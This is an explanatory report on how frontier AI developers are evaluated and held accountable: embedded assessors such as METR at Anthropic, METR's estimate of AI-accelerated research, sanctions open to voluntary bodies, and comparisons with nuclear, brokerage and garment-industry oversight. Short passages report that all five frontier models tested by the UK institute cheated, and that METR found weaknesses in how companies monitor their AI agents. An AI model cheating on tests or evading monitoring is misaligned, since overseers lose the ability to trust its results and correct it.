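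Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) then announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that the six people have company hardware and a workspace, and can use internal systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Boero (2026) led with their move into the company in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto what the team publishes.

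METR's earlier terms were much weaker. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing and prompted only a few minor changes. This is reassuring about that review, but it is little evidence of how Anthropic would have used the veto on a damning one, because readers see only the reviews that a company with a veto allows.

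Anthropic's other assessors have less access than METR and less freedom to publish. They include SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting company Accenture, which will test models and their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Because Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly, an Accenture team that wrote a harsh report would be criticising both a client and a supplier. Anthropic said in its announcement of the partnership that pooled or government money would be better.

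OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that studies their inner workings. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Goodfire took investment from Anthropic in 2025, so one of OpenAI's assessors has a financial tie to a close rival.

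METR staff have also tested how both companies monitor their AI agents internally and found weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*.

| Arrangement | What the assessor sees | Who pays | Scope | Developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's October review for Anthropic, on earlier terms | An internal risk report | METR's donors | One section of the report | Veto, and redaction of anything |
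| METR inside Anthropic | Nearly what the company's risk team sees | METR's donors | Risk assessments | Narrow redactions, no veto |
| Accenture inside Anthropic | Less than METR | Anthropic | Model tests, alignment and safeguards | More than over METR |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | What the agreed scope allows | Donors, in METR's case | Agreed with each assessor | Redaction of confidential information; can request delays |
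| US and UK government institutes | Models before release, by agreement | Taxpayers | Mainly security risks, such as weapons and hacking | Depends on the agreement |

Developers chose the assessor in all of the private arrangements. They cannot choose a different government, but they can decline to cooperate if testing is voluntary. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US institute, now CAISI, access to major new models before and after release. Later that year, the institute and its British counterpart jointly tested models from both companies.

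Government testers may know classified facts about weapons that a private assessor could not lawfully see, and their salaries do not depend on developers' fees. They can also publish unwelcome results, as the UK institute did when it found that all five frontier models it tested had cheated. But a government may withhold results to keep secrets or protect a national champion. It may also lack staff, which was part of the working group's concern about CAISI when the group planned the Standards Authority.

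### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026 is the best evidence so far of what assessors can produce with deep access. The assessors wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, and how much of the speedup came from AI helping with the research. If each model speeds up work on the next, models could gain dangerous abilities before anyone has prepared safeguards.

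In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR found in the private version. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

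METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that the company had already crossed an early-warning threshold in its own safety policy. Five days after METR published the review on 5 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The timing suggests that the review may have influenced Anthropic, but the company could have reached the same view by itself.

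METR measured the pace of Anthropic's progress with the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how the difficulty of test questions is distributed gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

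METR could not have done part of this analysis from outside. It had scores for models that Anthropic never released and the dates when most employees could start using them. A model can begin helping with research long before its public launch, so an outsider who plots progress by launch dates may notice an acceleration months late.

METR also drew on training records, data on computing power, company forecasts and about 15 interviews. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the increase, so if the pace doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times its old level.

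Outside assessors with internal access can also correct a company's weaker evidence. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated these answers as very loose evidence, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait weeks for a training run. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in its February risk report. METR agreed with the report's conclusion but wrote that the report did not adequately support it, partly because of the survey's sample size and framing.

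The public cannot check most of the evidence behind METR's November judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The evaluators' terms allowed them to say that Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether their findings depended on the redacted material. They also published a table of the important evidence that they could and could not discuss. Without permission to disclose the redactions, they might have left readers assuming that the benchmark analysis was METR's whole case.

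Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR reported the company's reasons without endorsing them, and told readers they had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

The reasons are plausible. A technique that speeds up AI research is commercially valuable, and publishing it could also speed up a race that Anthropic says it wants to slow. But because the same redactions here serve both safety and profit, an outsider can't tell which motive decided a particular case. Anthropic's description of its redaction rights as narrow doesn't resolve this, because in this assessment, most of which took place before the October announcement, they covered any non-public information.

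### How independent METR is

METR controlled its methods and conclusions, and used that freedom to contradict Anthropic in public. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis. METR relies on donations, and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It therefore avoids the direct dependence on fees that made Gujarat's auditors lenient.

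METR still depends on Anthropic for access. The company could decline individual requests, although what it provided exceeded METR's expectations. An assessor that wants to be invited back may choose its criticisms carefully, even if it takes no fee. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR cannot restrain the company because Anthropic could take away any authority METR has.

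Gyges also points to personal ties. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that many of these people would probably have to step aside under the rules for financial auditors. The field is small enough that strict rules of this kind might exclude a large share of the people able to do the work, at least for now.

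Gyges wrote in September, before METR published its disagreement with Anthropic over the pace of research. That disagreement counts against the suspicion that METR would simply repeat the company's account, but it does less to answer the point about authority, since Anthropic had agreed to the assessment and could end the arrangement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, credits Anthropic for allowing the investigation at all. A company that expected an embarrassing result might not have done so, a selection effect much like the one among companies that join voluntary programmes.

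The assessment was also modest in size, taking about two and a half full-time staff 11 weeks, or roughly half a person-year. METR neither requested nor received access to test the unreleased models itself, so it relied on the company's records and employees. The assessment looks closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1 on Brundage and colleagues' proposed scale, because it examined a company-wide question using a great deal of non-public information. It could not have ruled out a determined effort to deceive METR.

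The assessment is strong evidence that Anthropic's progress had accelerated if the reader trusts METR. A reader who does not must rely mainly on the benchmark analysis, whose range of 1.1 to 2.9 runs from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling.

### What a consortium could add

Anthropic wrote in September that there were no standards for what embedded assessors should see or how they should report, and no settled system for funding them. Each developer can therefore offer better or worse terms than its rivals, and readers have to study every arrangement before comparing the results. A consortium could make comparison easier by writing common terms.

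Those terms might require access to internal models and training records, interviews with staff, and an explanation for any request the company refused. They could also give every assessor METR's rights to disclose redactions and say whether those redactions affected its findings. Publication delays also need a limit, because a warning about a model may be of little use once its successor is out. METR published its assessment a week after its work at Anthropic ended, so even a sensitive report need not take long to publish.

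Developers might agree only to terms that the least willing member could accept. If the standard allowed a veto, Anthropic could return to its old terms and still comply. The consortium should therefore set a minimum and require each report to state its assurance level, so that developers that offer more access get credit for it.

Common terms would also make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient assessor. Suppose each assessor has a 20% chance of passing a developer that breaks the standard, and their mistakes are independent. If the developer quietly tries three assessors, the chance that at least one passes it is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. The developer could then publish only the favourable report, even if every assessor had worked honestly.

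A public register could prevent this if developers had to enter every assessment before it began. Medical researchers register clinical trials so that others notice when an unfavourable trial goes unpublished. If a developer ended an assessment early, the entry would remain, and the assessor could state whether it had finished the work. This would rule out the kind of quiet withdrawal that METR allowed in its pilot.

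Accreditation could help with problems that a single contract handles badly. Brundage and colleagues suggest several tiers of accreditation with endorsements for each speciality, so that an expert in biological weapons would not automatically qualify to judge a developer's security. They also want assessors to disclose financial relationships and observe a waiting period before moving between assessment and industry jobs. Under such rules, Accenture's business with Anthropic and Anthropic's stake in Goodfire would at least appear in the reports. For oversight of the accreditor, they propose a nonprofit whose standards need government approval.

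The list should also include assessors' own security. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. A developer that shares training secrets with several small organisations has reason to worry about the least secure of them. Common security requirements would reduce that worry and make it harder for a developer to use security as an excuse for refusing access.

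Disputes over redaction are the most difficult part, because a consortium of competitors is a poor judge of them. Its members should not see each other's secrets, and they all benefit from defining confidential information broadly. The consortium's independent directors could instead choose a second assessor, bound to secrecy, to read the full evidence and publish a short statement on whether the redactions were justified and whether it agreed with the conclusion. Civil society members might never see the evidence, but they could help choose that assessor, which they could not do under a private contract.

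A consortium also needs published evidence to write its standard. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can build a safety standard on judgements that other researchers cannot examine. Cotra also argues that talk of auditing and verification has moved faster than the science. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make claims precise enough for an auditor to confirm or refute. Cotra works for METR, but the essay gives a personal view.

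Another team could repeat the benchmark analysis in METR's assessment, but it could not learn from the published report how METR weighed the redacted evidence or apply the same reasoning at OpenAI. A consortium could require developers to release redacted evidence after a fixed period, perhaps 18 months, unless an independent reader found it still dangerous. Most of the details would probably have lost their commercial value by then, although a developer far behind the leaders might still learn something from them.

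## What a voluntary body can do to a member that breaks its rules

Suppose a developer skips half the safety tests a standard requires so it can release a model before a rival does. The early release is worth $500 million, and the developer thinks it has a 30% chance of being caught and punished. If it cares only about money, the chance of punishment times the sanction must exceed the gain to deter it (p × S > G), so the sanction must be more than $500 million ÷ 0.3, or about $1.7 billion.

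| Chance of discovery and punishment | Sanction needed to deter a $500 million breach |
|---|---|
| 10% | More than $5 billion |
| 30% | More than $1.7 billion |
| 60% | More than $833 million |
| 90% | More than $556 million |

Better auditing reduces the sanction a body needs, but the body also has to act on what the auditors find. If auditors discover 30% of breaches and the board punishes half of those, the probability that a breach is punished (p) is 15%, and the sanction has to double to $3.3 billion. MSI Integrity found that boards or certification bodies usually handle serious breaches, and that cases are prone to delay and indecision when the member disputes the finding.

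The sanction can be smaller if the body can also take away the gain, for instance by getting the model withdrawn before it earns anything. The developer then keeps its $500 million only in the 70% of cases where it gets away with the breach, and a further penalty of about $1.2 billion is enough to deter it.

Members of a voluntary body can also leave. A company won't pay a fine larger than the value of its membership, so S can't exceed that value. In the invented example of three companies choosing whether to join, the average company expelled from the moderate scheme would lose its net gain of $7 million a year, or $70 million over ten years. With a 30% chance of punishment, that deters only breaches worth less than $21 million. FINRA is less limited in this way because most brokerage firms have to belong.

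### From private warnings to expulsion

The mildest sanction is a private warning. At Responsible Care, such warnings reportedly led some of the slowest companies to resign. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations had more success. In 1987 the US nuclear regulator shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The Institute wrote a scathing letter to the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, about its management, and the company's president and chairman stepped down in 1988. The letter was effective because the plant could not reopen without the regulator's approval.

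Publicity takes few resources, but many bodies avoid it. MSI Integrity found that only 11 of 18 bodies with the power to discipline members listed those they had suspended or expelled. The Fair Labor Association was more open in 2012, when it published an investigation that described excessive overtime and dozens of other problems at Foxconn, which assembles Apple's products. Foxconn fixed many of the problems, but at the end of 2013 many of its employees were still working more overtime than Chinese law allowed.

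Suspension can be expensive for a member whose customers care about it. In 2016 the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil suspended the certification of IOI, a Malaysian producer, after a complaint about forest and peatland clearance by its Indonesian subsidiaries. Unilever, Mars, Kellogg and other large buyers moved to stop buying from IOI. IOI sued the Roundtable in Switzerland but dropped the case about a month later. It drew up a plan to address the complaint, and the Roundtable lifted the suspension after four months.

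The Roundtable had much less influence over Lonsum, an Indonesian plantation company belonging to the food group Indofood. In 2018 the Roundtable found that Lonsum had violated labour standards and ordered it to correct the problems. Instead, Lonsum and Indofood left early the next year. Indofood had less to lose than IOI because it sold much of its palm oil to Indonesian consumers, few of whom asked for the Roundtable's label.

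A company can also survive for a long time without a label. FSC cut its ties with Asia Pulp & Paper in 2007 over the destruction of natural forest in Indonesia. The company lost some customers, including the office-supply chain Staples, but remained one of the world's largest paper producers. It evidently still valued FSC's approval, since in 2023 it was negotiating to restore ties.

Some voluntary bodies expel members, though often for breaches that are easy to prove. The UN Global Compact, a large corporate responsibility programme, has removed thousands of companies, mostly for failing to submit an annual report. A frontier AI body could expel a developer for missing a reporting deadline, but agreeing that a member's safety tests had been inadequate would probably be much harder.

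### The Bangladesh Accord

Unlike the other sanctions, damages under a contract still apply to a company that resigns after a breach. The best-known attempt to use such damages is the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, an agreement between clothing brands and trade unions.

Unions had been asking for a binding agreement since before the country's worst factory disasters. PVH, which owns Calvin Klein, signed an early version in 2012, and the German retailer Tchibo followed. But the agreement needed four companies to take effect, and no others joined, even after a fire at the Tazreen factory killed more than 110 people that November.

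On 24 April 2013, the Rana Plaza building collapsed. Searchers found brands' labels and order documents in the rubble, and more than a million people signed petitions. The unions had already drafted most of an agreement. H&M, the largest buyer of clothes from Bangladesh, agreed within three weeks to sign the Accord, which made it easier for its competitors to follow. About 40 companies had joined by the middle of May. The Accord eventually had more than 200 signatories and covered about 1,600 factories with over two million workers.

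The contract placed several obligations on the brands:

- They had to disclose their Bangladeshi suppliers and require them to accept independent inspections.
- They had to make sure that suppliers could afford the repairs, through loans, better prices or other means.
- They had to stop buying from any factory that refused to take part or make repairs.
- They had to pay for the programme according to how much they bought, up to $500,000 a year.

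Brands and unions had equal numbers of votes on the steering committee, which had a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization. A union that thought a brand had broken its promises could complain to the committee, which had 21 days to decide. Either side could then go to arbitration, a private process in which the parties agree to accept a tribunal's decision. Courts in the brand's home country could enforce that decision under an international treaty.

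Engineers inspected the factories for fire, electrical and structural hazards. The Accord published each factory's report and repair plan, so a worker or journalist could look up a building and see which repairs were late. Most factories missed their original deadlines, but by 2020 the Accord reported that more than 90% of the repairs identified in the first inspections were complete. More than 100 factories that failed to cooperate lost the right to supply any Accord brand.

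The unions used the arbitration clause twice, bringing cases in 2016 against two brands whose names remain confidential. They accused the brands of failing to make suppliers carry out repairs on time and failing to help suppliers pay for the work. Both brands settled. One agreed to pay $2.3 million, with $2 million for repairs at more than 150 factories and the rest for a union fund supporting workers.

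That sum is far below the $1.7 billion in the example, but the brands also had much less to gain from breaking the rules. A retailer that neglected its duties saved some money on repairs, whereas a developer that skips a safety test might beat its main rival to market.

It is harder to show that the contract made the factories safer. Gap objected to the legal liability the Accord created, and together with Walmart and other North American companies it set up a competing programme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. Unions were not parties to the Alliance and could not take its members to arbitration. When it closed at the end of 2018, the Alliance reported that its factories had completed 93% of their repairs. Both programmes published inspection results and cut off uncooperative factories, and those measures may have mattered more than the right to sue a brand. But the Alliance competed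 with the Accord for public approval and might have been weaker without that competition.

The Accord was vulnerable in other ways. It lasted only five years, so a brand could leave by not signing the next agreement. A factory that the Accord had dropped took it to court in Bangladesh, and the resulting orders threatened to close the Accord's local office. In 2020 a new body took over the inspections, with factory owners on its board as well as brands and unions. A successor agreement between brands and unions began in 2021 and later expanded to Pakistan.

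The clothing brands promised to put pressure on their suppliers, who had to rebuild staircases and install fire doors, whereas a frontier developer would be promising to restrain itself. The closest equivalent to the brands' agreement would be a contract between civil society groups and large customers, such as banks and hospitals, in which the customers agreed to buy only from developers that had passed inspection. Those customers could lose access to a better model, but they would not be giving up a lead in AI development.

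### What competition law allows

Rivals that jointly punish another company can break competition law even when they have a good reason. American courts ban some agreements outright, such as those to fix prices. They judge most others under the *rule of reason*, weighing whether an agreement does more harm than good to competition. Safety does not automatically count as a benefit. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that lower prices would lead to dangerous structures.

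Two other Supreme Court cases deal more directly with sanctions. In 1985 the Court decided that a buying cooperative of stationery shops did not automatically break the law by expelling a member. The expulsion would have been more suspect if the cooperative had controlled something the shop needed to compete. In 1961 the Court let a manufacturer of gas burners sue an industry association that refused to give its burner a seal of approval. Gas companies in the association would not supply gas for burners without the seal, so their customers could not use the manufacturer's burner.

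A consortium could probably withdraw a certificate legally if it had clear rules and held a fair hearing. An agreement by Google, Microsoft and Amazon to stop renting computing power to an expelled developer would carry much more legal risk. The threat might satisfy the deterrence condition, because losing that computing power could cost the developer billions. Courts are therefore most likely to forbid the sanctions that have the best chance of working.

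Customers have already sued over something much less formal than a joint penalty. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed a proposed nationwide class action in federal court in California. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that Amodei published an essay on 12 September calling for the industry to cooperate on a slowdown, and that Altman, Hassabis and SpaceXAI's Elon Musk publicly agreed with his proposals the same day. The subscribers claim that this was an illegal agreement and that slower progress would reduce the value of what they pay for.

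According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the subscribers object to rivals agreeing to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, and they accept that the companies may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

The subscribers may struggle to prove that a few public statements amounted to an agreement, or that they lost anything as a result. But a consortium's written scale of fines for releasing models too early would make the agreement easy to prove. Successful plaintiffs in American antitrust cases can recover three times their losses, so a consortium's lawyers would have to take even a fairly weak claim seriously.

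Amodei had anticipated the antitrust problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to start work. Some senators tried to add an exemption to a defence bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). But Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for both regulation and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration later called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

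For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of independent antitrust specialists whether the law should treat an agreed slowdown as ordinary safety cooperation or give it special protection. Most of them did not want a formal exemption either, but thought official guidance would be useful. One pointed out that industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another cited the 1978 engineering case and argued that competition agencies have neither the authority nor the expertise to weigh safety against competition.

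The Chamber did not ask about joint penalties, but the answers are relevant because fines for early release would be a way to enforce a slowdown. Several panellists recommended the business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. A consortium could submit its sanctions for review before it launched. The letter would not stop subscribers from suing, but it would show that the companies had acted openly. Miller also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

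A penalty's effect on competition also depends on the offence. Fining a developer for falsifying a test result does not restrict competition the way fining it for launching in March instead of June might. It would also help to have an independent panel decide each case, because rivals benefit when a developer has to stop selling a model. A multistakeholder body has an advantage over an industry body here, provided its outside members can outvote the companies.

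### Scores that need no consent

An outside organisation can score developers that are not its members, so they cannot avoid a bad score by resigning. Publishing the score also raises fewer antitrust problems, because the organisation is not a competitor.

The Future of Life Institute describes its AI Safety Index as a way to create "reputational pressure". For the July 2026 edition, seven experts reviewed nine companies against 37 indicators, using public material and an optional company survey. The table compares the overall grades with those from the previous edition, in December 2025.

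| Developer | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− |
| xAI | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F |

Of the eight companies graded both times, one improved, four got worse and three stayed the same. If low grades were enough to change companies' behaviour, more of them would probably have improved. Still, the experts decide for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, so some of the decline could reflect stricter marking. The companies might also have done worse without the index.

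There is also little reason to credit the index for the improvements that did occur. The Future of Life Institute reports that five companies published or updated fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the EU. The deadlines explain this at least as well as the grades do. One of the five was xAI, whose overall grade still fell to an F.

The index does make specific recommendations, and the next edition can check whether companies followed them. For example, it advises OpenAI to remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group, and it advises Meta to set up audits of its safety framework. It is much easier for a journalist or investor to ask whether a company has followed such advice than whether it deserves a C or a C+.

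Outside scoring best deters conduct that outsiders can see. They are certain to notice if a company never publishes a safety framework, but they may not notice if it quietly ignores the one it has. The harm from a bad score also depends on how others respond. IOI gave in because Unilever and other customers acted on its suspension, but there is no sign yet that many customers have dropped a developer because of its safety grade.

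Gray Swan's new tracker may be more useful to customers because it scores particular models. Whitehead (2026) reports in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that open-weight models did worst. A bank choosing an AI agent could act on that immediately. But scorers can have conflicts of interest. Zico Kolter, one of Gray Swan's founders, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and an OpenAI model had the lowest cheating rate in the tracker. The result may be accurate, but outsiders cannot easily check it without the private test questions.

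### What AI bodies can do today

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a definition of accountability with three conditions: outsiders can observe a company's conduct, a competent body can demand an explanation, and that body can impose consequences. Rost compares six ways of governing AI and describes developers' voluntary commitments as the weakest in institutional design. Public scoring helps outsiders observe conduct, but existing AI bodies have very little ability to impose consequences.

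| Sanction | Who could use it against a frontier developer | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Private warning | Any body the developer belongs to | Outsiders would not know about it |
| Publicity | Future of Life Institute, Gray Swan and other outside scorers | Depends on customers, staff or lawmakers reacting |
| Suspension or loss of a label | Certification bodies for ISO/IEC 42001 | The certificate covers management, not the safety of a particular model |
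| Expulsion | Frontier Model Forum, in principle | It still had all six of its members in December 2025 |
| Damages under contract | None of the existing bodies | A developer would first have to sign a binding agreement |

The powers of the planned Standards Authority are still undefined, so its founders could include an arbitration clause in the membership agreement. They would have to decide who could bring a case. Google might hesitate to accuse OpenAI if it expected OpenAI to retaliate, whereas the unions in Bangladesh had no such worry about the brands. The founders could let an independent director or a civil society group bring cases, and provide enough money for lawyers and technical experts.

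Members could not just write a $1.7 billion fine into their agreement, because American courts generally refuse to enforce an agreed sum that is meant to punish a company rather than compensate for a reasonable estimate of the harm. A safer agreement would let arbitrators order a developer to complete the missing tests and keep the model off the market until it had done so. If the arbitrators could act before the release, the developer would lose the head start that made the breach worthwhile. A developer might still refuse to sign, but it would have to decide before anyone knew which company would face the first claim.

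## Law, insurance and public purchasing behind private standards

Companies obey an arbitrator partly because a court will enforce the decision. Insurers, regulators and large customers can support a private body's decisions in similar ways. Two American bodies have had such support for decades. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects nuclear plants on behalf of the companies that run them, and FINRA, the model for Hassabis's plan, polices brokerage firms.

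### INPO and the nuclear plants

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. The same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, but nobody had passed on a clear warning. US nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December to share such lessons and inspect each other's plants.

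About every two years, a team of around 20 people spends roughly two weeks at each nuclear plant. Several work at other companies' plants, so they are hard to fool. They watch crews at work, interview staff and grade the plant from 1 (best) to 5. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes private yearly meetings at which chief executives learned one another's grades.

Plant owners insure their reactors through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires INPO membership and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. A company that left INPO could lose its cover on a plant worth billions of dollars, so membership is effectively required, though formally voluntary.

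Federal law gives the companies another reason to care about each other's safety. Each site carries $500 million of liability insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of every reactor in the country must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, in instalments. A company with ten reactors could owe nearly $1.6 billion for an accident at another company's plant.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission backs up INPO's oversight. It keeps its own inspectors at every plant and can order a plant to shut down, as it did at Peach Bottom in 1987. According to Rees, INPO had already criticised that plant's management for years without getting the changes it wanted.

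In 1980 a typical American reactor had about seven unplanned emergency shutdowns, and by the 2000s most went a year without one. The improvement wasn't all due to INPO, because the regulator also tightened its rules over the same period. Both missed a serious danger at the Davis-Besse plant, where workers found in 2002 that leaking acid had, over several years, eaten a hole the size of a football in the reactor's steel lid.

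INPO keeps its reports confidential, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the regulator withhold its copies from the public. Secrecy probably makes plant staff more candid, but people who live near a plant can't find out its grade and have to trust the regulator.

After the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010, a presidential commission recommended that oil companies create an institute like INPO, independent of the industry's lobby, the American Petroleum Institute. The commission also warned that oil companies compete more than nuclear operators do and have more technology to keep secret from each other. In 2011 the American Petroleum Institute instead set up a Center for Offshore Safety within its own organisation.

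### FINRA and the brokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory association of brokers, oversees about 3,200 firms. Congress authorised such associations in 1938, but until 1983 a firm could choose direct supervision by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) instead. Congress then closed that option for nearly every firm that deals with the public.

The SEC checks FINRA's work at several points. FINRA must submit proposed rules to the SEC, which invites public comment and generally decides whether they take effect. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. FINRA's board also has more public members than industry members.

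The penalties can be large. In 2021 FINRA fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million for failures that included misleading customers and outages. Expulsion is worse because it ends a firm's business with the public, so the most a firm can lose (S in the deterrence condition) is its whole business.

Neither compulsory membership nor a government overseer guarantees good policing. FINRA's own 2009 review found that the organization had missed opportunities to uncover Allen Stanford's fraud of about $7 billion, despite several warnings. The SEC, which oversees FINRA, had missed the fraud too.

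In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because a private body may not use that much government power unsupervised. An AI body with similar legal powers would probably need government review too, but a purely voluntary body would not, because it can only take away membership.

| Support | INPO | FINRA | Planned Standards Authority |
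|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory membership | In practice, through the insurer | By law | No |
| Insurance that depends on its findings | Yes | No | No |
| Members pay for each other's accidents | Yes, by law | Partly, through a fund for customers of failed firms | No |
| Power to fine | No, but the regulator can | Yes | Undefined |
| Regulator that can close a member's business | Yes | Yes | None assigned to this task |
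| Government review of its rules and penalties | Limited | Extensive | None |

The planned Authority may be able to fine its members under contract, but insurers or lawmakers would have to supply the other supports.

### What the White House accord requires

The White House accord of 29 September comes closest to federal pressure behind private AI audits. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. President Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

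The accord itself gave no dates. The companies agreed on them in early December with the White House's SI Force, which the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company promised:

- By 31 December 2026, it will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls.
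- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The auditors will therefore arrive a month before the standards are due, and each company will write its own standards. Stan points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could keep its December promise by signing a contract on December 31.

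The dates are still useful, because a journalist can check in January whether each company has hired someone. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon kept a similar promise after the Seoul summit, when they published safety frameworks by a deadline. The accord could also give the planned Authority its first customers, if the companies told their auditors to use the Authority's standard.

One of the SI Force's vice chairs is Andrew Ferguson, who also runs the Federal Trade Commission. This may reassure companies that worry about the antitrust risk of agreeing on common deadlines.

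### The June order and the export controls

On 2 June, Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which directs agencies to design a voluntary framework for early government access to AI models. The National Security Agency's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The limit was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

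Thirty days is a maximum, as it was in Hassabis's proposal. But the period ends when trusted partners get the model, so the government may have had it for more than thirty days by the time it reaches the public. The order's threshold also concerns only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking might not meet it.

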